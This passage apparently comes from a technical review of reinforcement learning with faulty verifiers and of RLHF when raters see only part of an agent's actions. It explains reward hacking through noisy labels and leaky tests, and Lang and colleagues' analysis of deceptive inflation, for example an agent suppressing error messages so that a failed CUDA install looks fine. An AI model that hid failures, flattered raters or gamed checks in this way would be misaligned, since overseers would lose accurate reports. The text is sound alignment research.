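On a very hard problem, false positives hide the rare right answer among many wrong ones that the verifier also accepted, and on a very easy problem, false negatives hide the rare wrong answer among right ones that it also rejected. With a perfect verifier, the verdicts on such problems hardly vary, so normalisation gives the rare answer a large weight. Verifier errors make the verdicts vary more, which reduces that weight. Late in training, cutting the share of wrong answers by a factor of 100 takes about 10 times as many steps with a perfect verifier, but about 100 times as many if the verifier sometimes rejects right answers.

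Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs while randomly corrupting the checker's verdicts. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was above roughly zero and fell when it was below.

The equation assumes small updates and averages over infinitely many answers per problem. It also ignores any effect that learning one problem has on another. The model must give the right answer at least occasionally, because training can't strengthen an answer that never appears. The most doubtful assumption is that the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong answer.

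Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 20% of the time, makes one particular mistake 30% of the time, and makes other mistakes 50% of the time. The verifier accepts every right answer and that one mistake, but rejects the other mistakes. Its false positive rate is 30/80, or 37.5%, so J is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, which looks safe. But the right answer and the accepted mistake earn the same reward. Rad and colleagues show that when several answers earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start gradually displaces the rest. In this example, the accepted mistake displaces the right answer. As the other mistakes also disappear, the false positive rate rises towards 100% and J falls towards zero.

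### Experiments that seem to disagree

Four studies from 2026 give very different impressions of how much error a developer can accept. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that performance fell at every level of error tested. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that two combinations of model and subject got worse once half the labels (the reference answers that the verifier compares with the model's) were wrong. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found large drops in performance that relabelling could mostly repair. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found almost no harm from software tests that let faulty programs through.

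| Study | Model and task | Errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | Random flips | Accuracy rises if J > 0 and falls if J < 0 |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | The model's own wrong answers as labels | Accuracy 1.5% lower than with clean labels at 10% wrong, and 9.8% lower at 100% |
| Zhu and Kang | Five models, database queries | Human mistakes in 62% of examples | Accuracy 5–12% lower than with corrected examples |
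| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | Labels that the model hardly ever writes | Average score 44.5 at 10% wrong, 38.7 at 30% and 36.1 at 50%, from 24.8 before training |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen and Llama; mathematics, science and graph problems | Up to 90% wrong labels | Llama on mathematics and Qwen on graph problems get worse from 50% |
| Zhang | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, Python | Tests that always accept certain faulty programs | Pass rate 0.20 points lower than with stricter tests |

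The percentages in the third column measure different kinds of error. When a verifier flips 30% of its verdicts at random, a right answer to any problem is still more likely than a wrong one to earn the reward. When 30% of the labels are wrong, right answers never earn the reward on those problems and always earn it on the rest.

### Why a wrong label can do more harm than random errors

Rad and colleagues' J can be calculated separately for each problem. If a problem's answer key is wrong, the verifier rejects every right answer, so the true positive rate is zero and J can't be positive. Its exact value depends on whether the model ever gives the key's wrong answer.

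Yang and colleagues call a wrong label inactive if the model never produces it. The verifier then rejects every answer to the problem, so J is 0, GRPO gives every answer a weight of 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. They call a wrong label active if the model sometimes produces it. J is then negative, and training makes the model produce that wrong answer more often.

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, and a model writes 12 in half its attempts, 15 in a quarter, and other numbers in the rest. If the label is 7,000,000, the model learns nothing from its attempts because it almost never writes that number. If the label is 15, the model learns to write 15. In both cases, the average J over a large set of problems could be well above zero, even though training pushes the model toward the wrong answer on every problem where the wrong label matches an answer it already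 tends to give.

Language models don't learn each problem separately, however. A method that the model learns from a correctly labelled problem can help with a mislabelled one. Yang and colleagues saw this in a run where half the labels were wrong. At first, accuracy on mislabelled problems rose about as fast as on the others, and only later did it fall behind. They prove that right answers to mislabelled problems become more likely early in training if the share of wrong labels is below

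γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the updates from correctly labelled and mislabelled problems, and γ measures how much learning from the first kind helps with the second. If G_c and G_n are equal, the limit is 50% when γ is 1 and 20% when γ is 0.25. The theorem also assumes that, before training starts, the model is more likely to give the right answer than the wrong label.

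Their remedy, online label refinement, uses this early progress to correct the labels. After an initial period, it replaces a problem's label with the model's most common answer if that answer has become more frequent over time and was also the most common one in earlier rounds. In the example, if the share of 12s rises from 50% to 65% while 12 stays the most common answer, the label changes to 12.

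With half the labels wrong and inactive, the method raised the average score from 36.1 to 44.9, about the same as with only 10% wrong. Across all the error levels tested, the average gain on mathematics was 3.6 points for inactive labels and 3.9 for active ones. The method's weakness is that a mistake passes both tests if the model makes it more and more consistently, which active wrong labels encourage.

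Inactive labels cause surprisingly large losses, given that they never reward a wrong answer. When half the labels were inactive, Yang and colleagues' model still had 400 correctly labelled problems. Rahman and colleagues found that a small Qwen model learned about as much mathematics from eight problems as from 2,048. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but the amount of useful data may not explain the losses. Rahman and colleagues repeated their eight problems to fill every batch, whereas about half of each batch in Yang and colleagues' run would have contributed nothing to training.

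### Mistakes the model already makes

Zhu and Kang deliberately made their labels active by drawing them from wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced and training the same model on them. They think the loss comes from a loop in which training rewards the model for mistakes it already tends to make.

Shao and colleagues had earlier used the same set and reported that a model trained entirely on wrong labels came within 5% of one trained on clean labels. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong labels and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and some labels stated the right answer in a different form. Zhu and Kang then used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, compared the labels with these lists using a program and another language model, and checked samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the set and left 12,769 problems with wrong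 labels.

After training on this cleaned set, the model scored 9% lower on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems, than it did after training on correct labels. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box, right or wrong. It still beat the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem, but scored up to 6.1% lower when they had several.

Rad and colleagues' equation predicts a worse outcome. If every label is an active wrong one, J is negative on every problem and accuracy should fall to zero. But the equation describes the problems used in training, and the benchmarks use new ones. The model also has to put its answer in a box to earn any reward, and learning to do this improves its score even if the labels are wrong.

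Errors in real labels can be just as harmful. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with the database queries that answer them, and found human mistakes in 372, often because the question was ambiguous. Correcting them improved accuracy by 5–12% across five models. A person who misreads an ambiguous question may well write the same query as a model that misreads it, which would make the label active.

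Zhu and Kang also tried the forward correction and four other proposed improvements to GRPO with half the mathematics labels wrong. None did noticeably better than ordinary GRPO, and all scored more than 3% below training on clean labels on MATH-500. This doesn't contradict Cai and colleagues' mathematics, because their correction assumes the same error rates for every problem. In Zhu and Kang's test, the false negative rate was 0 on half the problems and 100% on the other half, so no single r₁ describes both. But mislabelled problems are common, so the correction's 2-point gain with one kind of error is a poor predictor of its effect with another.

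The effect of wrong labels also depends on the model. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama reached nearly the same training reward whatever share of the mathematics labels was wrong, which suggests that it memorised the wrong answers as well as the right ones. Qwen was more resistant to wrong labels on mathematics, which they attribute to its earlier training on mathematical text. It lost this resistance on graph problems, which such text rarely covers. A Llama model also became much more resistant after further training on mathematical text together with worked examples that spell out the reasoning, but not after fine-tuning on final solutions without the reasoning.

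### Tests that always pass the same bug

A software test suite makes a different kind of error, one that repeats and so doesn't average out. If no test uses an empty list, a program that fails only on empty lists will pass every time. Zhang cites an audit of two public collections of programming tasks, in which the tests for more than a quarter of the tasks checked accepted at least one wrong solution.

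Zhang fixed the design and main hypotheses before collecting the data, to rule out choosing a favourable analysis afterwards. The model trained on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP collection. One group of runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used a separate set of about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds and the 400 training steps.

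The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. But on new tasks, the models trained with the strict tests scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained with the weak tests (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang had decided in advance to treat a gap of less than 1.5 points as negligible.

Some faulty programs earned rewards. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the weak tests but failed the strict ones, and judged that about 48% had real bugs. In the other cases, the tests were at fault. The share with real bugs was 45% and 63% in two other model families.

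But the share of these programs didn't grow during training in any of the three families. It was already at its long-run level in the first steps, and the untrained models made the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that training probably only kept rewarding bugs the models already wrote, rather than teaching them to exploit the tests.

J helps explain why this does less harm than a wrong label. A weak test suite normally accepts correct programs, so the true positive rate stays near 1 and J doesn't become negative. Training still favours correct programs over those with bugs that the tests catch, but not over those with bugs that the tests miss. A weak test suite should therefore cause harm mainly where a missed bug is more common than the correct solution when training starts.

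Developers can look for such tasks before training. Zhang took 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the strict ones. This count predicted which tasks would reward faulty programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

The result covers small models, short tasks and brief training. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might find gaps in the checker that the untrained model never hits, and then produce bugs that the untrained model doesn't. Zhang also cites controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which persistent false positives kept some runs below the best result and made others collapse. The outcome depended on which wrong answers the verifier accepted, and the overall error rate predicted it poorly.

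The type of error therefore explains much of the disagreement, including the difference between Zhu and Kang's losses and Zhang's near-zero effect. It doesn't explain why simple random errors hurt Cai and colleagues' uncorrected runs, when Rad and colleagues' model kept improving under random errors as long as J was positive. The studies also used different models, tasks and training lengths, so they can't show exactly how much of the difference comes from the errors.

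### Gains from random rewards

In 2025 Shao and colleagues reported that coin-flip rewards greatly improved the scores of Qwen's mathematics models on MATH-500, even though a verifier that flips a coin has a J of zero, so the model should learn nothing from it. Most other model families they tried gained much less.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the dispute that followed. Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) can rise in one update. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 60% can rise to 72%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random rewards might therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write, which for a Qwen model is good mathematics.

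Wu and colleagues suspected contamination instead. They found signs that Qwen's models had seen MATH-500 problems before the test, in which case training with random rewards might only have helped them recall the answers. Oertell and colleagues found that random rewards didn't reliably improve performance and sometimes reduced it. They attributed the earlier gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation.

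Chen and colleagues prove limits on the effect of clipping and conclude that it gives the model no useful signal about which answers are right. Clipping makes the model's output less varied, but they found that this alone doesn't improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Qwen model, and say contamination can't fully explain these gains.

Training on random labels differs from training on random rewards because the verifier still compares each answer with a fixed number. When Zhu and Kang replaced every label with a random integer from 1 to 1,000, Qwen2.5-Math-7B finished 6.7% to 27.8% below its untrained score, depending on the benchmark. The benchmarks included two competitions whose problems appeared after the model's release, so the model could not have memorised those answers.

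## Human raters who see only part of what happened

If a household robot's owner sees only the kitchen, the robot can earn praise by moving the mess into the hallway. Similarly, when ChatGPT looks something up on the web, users rate its answer without seeing the pages it read. In 2024, OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train models on such ratings. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) works out what RLHF teaches a system when its raters see only part of what it did.

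### What comparisons reveal to a learner when the rater sees everything

They start from the Boltzmann choice rule, which multiplies the difference between the two returns by a number β that sets how reliably the rater picks the better trajectory. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return. If β is 1, a rater who prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time must value A at 1 more than B, and B at 2 more than C. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2023 that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the return of every possible trajectory up to one harmless additive constant. The comparisons may not determine the reward for each step, but the best policy depends only on the returns.

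### A rater who has to guess

Lang and colleagues keep this rule but change what the rater sees. The agent moves through a trajectory s, while the rater sees only an observation record o, such as a view of the kitchen. From o she forms a belief B(s | o), which is a probability for each trajectory that might have produced it. She then values the record at the expected return under her belief:

(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

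Suppose the owner sees a clean kitchen. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the robot cleaned it properly, for a return of 10, and a 10% chance that it dumped everything in the hallway, for a return of −10. She therefore estimates the return as 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, whichever of the two the robot did.

Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything. It converts her choices into differences in return, as before, and attaches them to what the robot actually did. If each trajectory always produces the same observations, the learned return function is, up to a constant,

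G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

where O(s) is the record that the rater sees. Training then maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs over the policy's episodes, instead of J, the average true return. Cleaning and dumping both get 8. If cleaning occasionally leaves a plate in view, dumping gets the higher average.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because this result already assumes unlimited data. Direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem because it fits the same choices.

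J_obs would equal J, however, if the rater knew exactly which policy the robot was following and reasoned perfectly about its effects. An owner who knew that her robot always dumps the mess in the hallway would take a clean kitchen as evidence of a dirty hallway. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, and in their main model the rater's belief stays the same whatever policy the robot learns.

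### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The rater can value a trajectory too highly or not highly enough. Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error E⁺ and an underestimation error E⁻:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

In the kitchen example, dumping has an overestimation error of 18 and cleaning has an underestimation error of 2. A policy's errors are the averages over its episodes.

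A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if the rater overrates it more (a higher average overestimation error) and it scores better in training (a higher J_obs). The definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything or to have any idea what the rater believes.

Overjustification means that a policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower true return. Lang and colleagues compare such a policy to a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser gets a more accurate picture of it, but they don't get to the next steps.

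Their main theorem applies when observations are deterministic. In that case, a policy that is optimal for J_obs but not for J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any policy that is optimal for J but not for J_obs.

The proof is short. For every trajectory, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, so for every policy, the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error equals J_obs − J. Switching from the truly optimal policy to the one that looks best therefore gives

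gain in J_obs + loss in J = rise in overestimation + fall in underestimation

Both terms on the left are positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. A rise in overestimation combined with the gain in J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation combined with the loss in J is overjustification.

The theorem doesn't limit how much true return the policy loses, and a rater's error in judging a policy is a poor guide to the policy's quality. Suppose a rater can't tell excellent work from terrible work, or good work from mediocre work. She rates excellent work below good work because it might be terrible, so training settles on good work. She underrates the good work too, because it might be mediocre, but the policy is still worse than one that produces excellent work.

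### Hiding a failed installation

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that runs calculations on the graphics card. The rater sees only a log. If the agent installs CUDA normally, the log shows either success or an error. The agent can instead add an instruction that discards error messages, so that the log shows successes but not failures.

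Installing the drivers is worth 1 and installing CUDA is worth 10. A failed CUDA installation is worth −5, and hiding the failure subtracts a penalty r, because the rater would dislike not being told. The total is therefore 11 after a success, −4 after a logged failure, −4 − r after a hidden failure, and 1 if the agent stops after the drivers.

Suppose the log shows that the drivers are in place but contains nothing about CUDA. Either the agent stopped there or it hid a failure. If h is the rater's suspicion, meaning the probability she gives to a hidden failure, the log is worth this much to her:

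(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

A logged failure is worth −4, so hiding errors stops being advantageous when h reaches 5/(5 + r). If the penalty r is 1, she has to be at least 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. The threshold falls to 50% with a penalty of 5 and 20% with a penalty of 20. The chance that the installation succeeds doesn't affect the threshold, because success looks the same under either command.

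With a 50% chance of success, a penalty of 1 and a suspicion of 50%, the paper's formulas give:

| Policy | True return | Apparent return | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Install CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Install CUDA, errors logged | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors over the one that logs them. This is an example of deceptive inflation, because hiding errors raises the apparent return by 1 and lowers the true return by 0.5, so overestimation rises by 1.5. If the raters' suspicion of hidden errors is 90%, the apparent return from hiding them drops to 3.3, and RLHF selects the policy that logs them.

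Suspicion solves the problem only if the installation is worth trying, which here means it succeeds more than a third of the time. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, the best policy is to stop after the drivers, for a true return of 1. But at a suspicion of 90%, stopping has an apparent return of −4.4, because the rater suspects that the agent tried and hid the failure. Installing CUDA with errors logged has the highest apparent return, −2.5, which is also its true return. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because an attempt with errors logged rules out a hidden failure. This overjustification lowers the true return by 3.5.

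In this case, RLHF never selects the best policy, and the rater's level of suspicion only changes which wrong policy it selects. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping, and a success looks better than either, so hiding errors always looks better to the rater than stopping.

### Logs that nobody wants to read

In a second example, the agent installs Python, which is worth 1. It may then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work, which is worth 5 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. By default the log shows only errors, so a successful NumPy installation doesn't appear in it. A "verbose" option makes the success visible but fills the log with detail that the rater doesn't want to read, which subtracts a penalty r from the reward.

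If the log shows Python and nothing else, either NumPy went in quietly or the agent never tried. Call the probability that the rater gives to the quiet success her trust. With a 50% chance of success and a penalty of 1, the returns are:

| Policy | True return | Apparent return, trust 10% | Apparent return, trust 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip NumPy | 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Install with the default log | 3 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
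| Install with the verbose log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

RLHF selects the verbose log when trust is below 30%, and the agent gives up some true return to show it did the work. Above 30%, RLHF selects skipping NumPy, because the rater assumes the job is done. It never selects the best policy, the default log, because skipping NumPy produces the same silent log with no risk of a visible error.

The policy that skips NumPy at a trust of 90% counts as deceptive inflation. It also meets the formal definition of overjustification, because its underestimation error and true return are both lower than the best policy's. The definition therefore covers more than the behaviour it is named after, since the agent here isn't proving anything to anyone.

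Lang and colleagues checked the thresholds by training reward models on a simulated rater's choices while varying the penalty and her belief. In the CUDA task, the learned policy switched exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy task, it did so in all but four cases. In those four, the agent used the verbose log although the formula predicted it would skip NumPy.

The agent may even hide or draw attention to things it didn't cause. In another example, some episodes begin in a bad state through no fault of the agent. RLHF selects a policy that gives up a later reward to make those episodes look as if they began well. If the starting state is lucky, RLHF can select a policy that accepts a loss to reveal it.

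### Why the rater can't fix this by judging differently

Even a wiser rater cannot always choose in a way that leads RLHF to the right policy. Lang and colleagues show this with an example that assumes almost nothing about how she chooses. Suppose a robot can wipe the kitchen counter or disinfect it. Disinfecting is better, but it leaves a stain 1% of the time. Otherwise, both leave the counter looking clean. The robot can also stain the counter deliberately.

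The owner can only compare clean-looking counters with stained ones, so no pattern of choices teaches the robot to disinfect. If she favours clean counters, it learns to wipe, because wiping never leaves a stain, and if she favours stained ones, it learns to stain the counter. If she is indifferent, it has no reason to prefer wiping, disinfecting or staining.

Any remedy therefore has to change what the rater sees or how the learner interprets her choices.

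### What a perfect model of the rater's belief can't recover

Belief-aware RLHF assumes the learner knows what the rater saw, how reliably she chooses and exactly what she believes after each observation. The learner can then fit a reward function whose expected returns, given her beliefs, match her choices. This avoids the false assumption that the rater sees everything, but it can still leave part of the return function undetermined.

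Lang and colleagues write the belief as a matrix B, with a row for each observation record and a column for each trajectory. In the CUDA task, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded error messages. Suppose the rater gives each possibility 50%. The relevant part of the matrix is then a row with two entries, and her valuation of the log is

0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 11 = 11

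The learner can infer the 11 from her choices but not the two returns behind it, which could also be 1 and 21, or −79 and 101. If the learner assigns 101 to a success with errors discarded, the best policy under the learned returns is to discard errors. The rater would make the same choices in all three cases, so collecting more of them can't correct the mistake.

In linear algebra, the changes that B averages to zero form its kernel, written ker B. Here it includes subtracting 10 from one return and adding 10 to the other. A second matrix, Γ, adds up the rewards of the states in each trajectory to give its return. The returns that some reward function can produce form its image, im Γ. The ambiguity theorem states that a return function G̃ from this image fits all the rater's choices if and only if

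G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in both ker B and im Γ

The constant c doesn't change which policy is best, just as it didn't when the rater saw everything, but G′ can. Lang and colleagues call the set of possible values of G′ the ambiguity. If G′ can only be zero, the comparisons determine every return up to a constant, even though the rater didn't see everything.

### How other trajectories can settle the question

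The NumPy task shows why im Γ matters. The rater can't tell a quiet success from an agent that stopped after Python, so B mixes their returns. But a return is a sum of rewards for states, and the learner can work out the return from stopping after Python by using three logs that leave no doubt:

| What happened | Return |
|---|---|
| Nothing installed | 0 |
| NumPy attempted without Python, which fails | −1 |
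| Python installed, then a failed NumPy attempt | 0 |

The failure lowers the return from doing nothing by 1. Python with a failure is worth 0, so Python without one must be worth 1. With a trust of 10%, the rater values the silent log at 1.5. The return x from a quiet success must then satisfy 0.9 × 1 + 0.1x = 1.5, so x is 6. This removes the ambiguity, although the rater never saw a quiet success that she could recognise. Efroni and colleagues' robot solved for the rewards that made up its evening totals in much the same way.

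Timing can also separate hidden states that look the same to the rater. In another example from the paper, two such states tend to last for different lengths of time. Suppose a robot leaves the kitchen and either mops the hallway or dumps rubbish there. The owner thinks it was mopping with probability 20% after a one-minute absence and 50% after a two-minute absence. If she values the one-minute absence at 0 and the two-minute absence at 3, compared with the robot staying in the kitchen, then mopping must be worth 4 a minute to her and dumping −1 a minute.

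Random misperception is easier to correct than a permanent blind spot. Suppose a rater compares two options worth −1 and 2 but mistakes each for the other a third of the time, and knows this. She values the option that looks worse at 0 and the one that looks better at 1. Given her error rate, a learner can multiply the difference by 3 to recover the true gap. Lang and colleagues show that in a case like this, the learner doesn't need a record of what she saw each time. Cai and colleagues applied a similar correction to verifiers with known error rates.

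When feedback leaves the reward ambiguous, modelling the rater's beliefs can do more harm than ignoring them. Suppose a rater can't tell two options apart, their true rewards are equal, and a third option that the rater can identify is better. Standard RLHF correctly chooses the third, because averaging two equal rewards doesn't change them. A belief-aware learner can infer only the average of the first two rewards, so it could assign a very high reward to one and a very low reward to the other, and then choose the wrong option. It needs another rule for choosing among the return functions that fit the feedback. Lang and colleagues don't settle on a rule, but suggest that the learner could act cautiously while it remains uncertain.

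### A small test with a known belief

Lang and colleagues compared standard and belief-aware RLHF on their two installation tasks, again with a simulated rater. They gave both versions her exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of trajectories and then computed the best policy for the learned reward. The belief-aware version also received her exact beliefs. The penalty r was 1 throughout:

| Task | Chance of success | Rater's belief | Standard RLHF | Belief-aware RLHF | Best policy |
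|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | Suspicion 50% | Hides errors | Hides errors | Logs errors |
| CUDA | 10% | Suspicion 90% | Logs errors | Stops after the drivers | Stops after the drivers |
| NumPy | 50% | Trust 90% | Skips NumPy | Default log | Default log |
| NumPy | 50% | Trust 10% | Verbose log | Default log | Default log |

Belief-aware RLHF found the best policy in three of the four settings, and standard RLHF in none. The one failure of belief-aware RLHF came from the ambiguity about CUDA described above. The second row has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. Only the two NumPy results follow from the theory. The test also can't show how the method would work with people, because nobody can enter their beliefs into a program.

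The improved policies also look worse to the rater. With a trust of 10%, the default log has an apparent return of 0.75 and the verbose log 2.5. A rater comparing the two finished agents by their logs would usually choose the one trained with standard RLHF.

### The objection that nobody knows what a rater believes

Belief-aware RLHF needs the probability that a rater assigns to each trajectory that could lie behind each observation, and these probabilities differ from person to person. Lang and colleagues acknowledge this is a serious obstacle. Their analysis also assumes that people compute expected returns and choose by the Boltzmann rule. They concede that real people do neither, regard these assumptions as optimistic, and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

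One of their replies is that the belief doesn't have to be exactly right. Suppose there is no ambiguity and the assumed belief matrix differs from the true one by at most ρ, measured by the matrix norm (the most that a matrix can stretch a vector of length 1). If ρ is small enough, the error in the inferred return function satisfies

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ ‖G‖ × XY(12XY² + 1)

Here Y is the norm of B and X is the norm of (BᵀB)⁻¹, both on the possible return functions. X is large when B nearly averages away some difference between those functions. The error shrinks to zero as ρ does, but the multiplier can be large. For the rater who confuses two options a third of the time, X is 9 and Y is 1, so the multiplier is 981. When ρ is only 0.01, the bound allows an error almost ten times the size of the returns, while a sharper bound for square matrices limits the error in any policy's estimated return to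 18% of their size.

In the NumPy task, a modest error about the rater's trust can make the learner prefer the wrong log. Her actual trust is 10%, and she values the silent log at 1.5. If the learner assumes that her trust is 20%, it solves 0.8 × 1 + 0.2x = 1.5, where x is the value of a quiet success, and gets 3.5 instead of 6. A verbose success is worth 5, so the learner prefers the verbose log, the mistake that the belief model was supposed to prevent. This happens whenever the assumed trust is above 12.5%.

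Developers might instead try to learn the belief from data, but they can't infer it from the rater's choices alone. A rater who values a silent log at 1.5 could have a trust of 10% and value NumPy at 5, or have a trust of 50% and value NumPy at 1. Mindermann and Armstrong showed in 2018 that a learner can't infer both how a person chooses and what the person values without further assumptions. Developers therefore need other evidence about beliefs, for instance from asking raters what they think happened.

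Lang and colleagues mention two ways to avoid modelling the rater's belief. Developers could combine many cheap ratings based on partial views with a few expensive ones based on a full view. Or the rater could question the system about what it did, which would help only if the answers were accurate. Getting a model to report the information it has accurately is an unsolved problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge. Their theory assumes that observations depend only on the state of the environment, so it leaves out the system's reports to the rater, such as when an agent that manages someone's savings reports gains that don't exist.

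### Beliefs about features

Lang and colleagues also doubted that people form beliefs about whole trajectories. A person reading a log of several thousand lines doesn't assign a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces trajectories with features, the higher-level properties a person cares about. Each trajectory has some amount of each feature, and its return is the sum of each amount multiplied by that feature's value. The rater uses the same values but multiplies them by the amounts she believes are present.

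In a 2017 experiment by Amodei and colleagues, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched on video and sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it. Standard RLHF attributes their praise to the hand's actual position. If the algorithm is also given what the evaluators believed, it can attribute the praise to grasping instead.

Suppose a rater values "near the ball" at 1 and "grasped" at 9, and the learner doesn't know these values. In one clip the hand is only near the ball, but she believes that both features are present and gives a score of 10. In another clip she can see a gap between the hand and the ball, and gives a score of 1. The learner can infer both values from these scores and her beliefs, so it knows that the behaviour in the first clip was worth only 1. If she had believed the ball was grasped every time the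 hand came near it, the learner would know only that the two values sum to 10. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if no such ambiguity remains. One sufficient condition is that linear combinations of the rater's beliefs across all the observations cover every combination of features that can occur.

The feature model also applies to raters who see everything but can't judge it. Someone can read every line of an attempted proof and still be wrong about whether it is correct. Wen and colleagues' trials suggest that such mistakes matter, because RLHF made language models better at misleading human evaluators who had limited time or expertise.

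Nobody has a list of the features that a rater uses, so Lang and Forré do not require an exact belief model. A belief model "covers" the true one if it can represent every return function that the true one allows, together with the resulting feedback. If the covering model is also complete, the learner can use it in place of the true one. For example, if some symmetry of the environment leaves a rater's features unchanged, a designer may be able to use that symmetry without knowing the features.

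Covering holds if a linear map translates the model's features into the rater's in a way that fits what she believes after each observation. Researchers who study the internals of language models already use a similar translation when they train sparse autoencoders, which map a model's internal activity linearly onto features that people can interpret. Lang and Forré propose adapting a large pretrained model to supply the features and beliefs, though the proposal is preliminary and their work is theoretical. The proposal would reduce what developers need to know about a rater, but they would still have to find out whether the pretrained model represents her mistakes and not only the facts.

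### When the hidden part is the rater's own state

A rater may also have moods and expectations that the learner can't see. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who is amused by one sentence of a chatbot's answer and frustrated by the next. Her satisfaction at each point depends on the text and on her internal state, which depends on everything that came before. Lang and colleagues instead assume a rater with no changing internal state but an incomplete view of the world.

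In Kausik and colleagues' model, the reward at each step is r(s, u, a), where s is the visible state, a is the action and u is the hidden internal state, or reward-state, such as a reader's mood. The learner never sees u or r, but it sees the text that produced the mood. At some steps it also receives feedback, such as a thumbs-up, whose average depends on r. Kausik and colleagues prove that the learner can replace the hidden state with the probability of each possible hidden state given the visible history, without changing the expected return of any policy. For example, if half of all readers are frustrated after a long introduction, the learner needs only their average satisfaction, not each reader's mood.

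This makes the problem learnable, unlike the CUDA example. In that example, the learner can see whether the agent discarded error messages, but the rater's choices carry no information about the difference in value. Here, the feedback depends on the actual reward, and the learner can record everything that systematically affects it.

The remaining difficulty is the number of possible histories. A simple method treats the whole history as the state, but the number of episodes it needs can grow exponentially with episode length. Kausik and colleagues give two algorithms that avoid this exponential growth when learning how the visible state changes. The algorithms' regret still grows as the square root of the number of episodes, with a further term that depends on the complexity of the possible reward functions and how often feedback arrives.

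Feedback during an episode can help a great deal, as with the six-digit lock described earlier. Kausik and colleagues use a similar lock that clicks when every digit so far is right, but the click is sometimes too faint to hear. Trying each of the ten options for each digit ten times takes 600 attempts. If half of the clicks are audible, the chance of missing the right option at any given digit is then about 0.1%. The hidden state is the part of the combination entered so far, and each new state depends only on the previous one and the latest digit. For problems with this structure, Kausik and colleagues prove a regret bound for an existing algorithm, GOLF, that can be exponentially smaller than the bounds for their own two methods.

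Kausik and colleagues also study comparisons. When a company shows users two answers and asks which is better, the users have to read both, so the regret should count the shortfall of both. If one answer always comes from an old model whose answers are worth 4 less than the best possible, the regret averaged over the two answers can't fall below 2, however good the other answer becomes. Kausik and colleagues show that feeding comparisons into an unmodified algorithm designed for single ratings always fails to control this regret. They give a conversion that works for a large class of optimistic algorithms by changing their internal workings.

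Their framework treats the reader's satisfaction as the true reward, regardless of her mood. If an opening compliment makes her enjoy the rest of an answer more, it raises the return, and a system that learns to flatter her is correctly optimizing the objective. If the compliment only makes her overlook errors, her mood distorts her judgment, and the same behaviour is closer to deceptive inflation. The ratings could be identical in both cases, so the designer has to decide which model applies.

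## Rewards known only to another person: assistance games

RLHF fits a reward model to people's choices and then trains a system to maximise that model's output, even where the model is wrong. In an assistance game, the agent is told that its reward is whatever a particular person wants, that only she knows what this is, and that her behaviour is evidence about it. The agent never receives a finished reward function.

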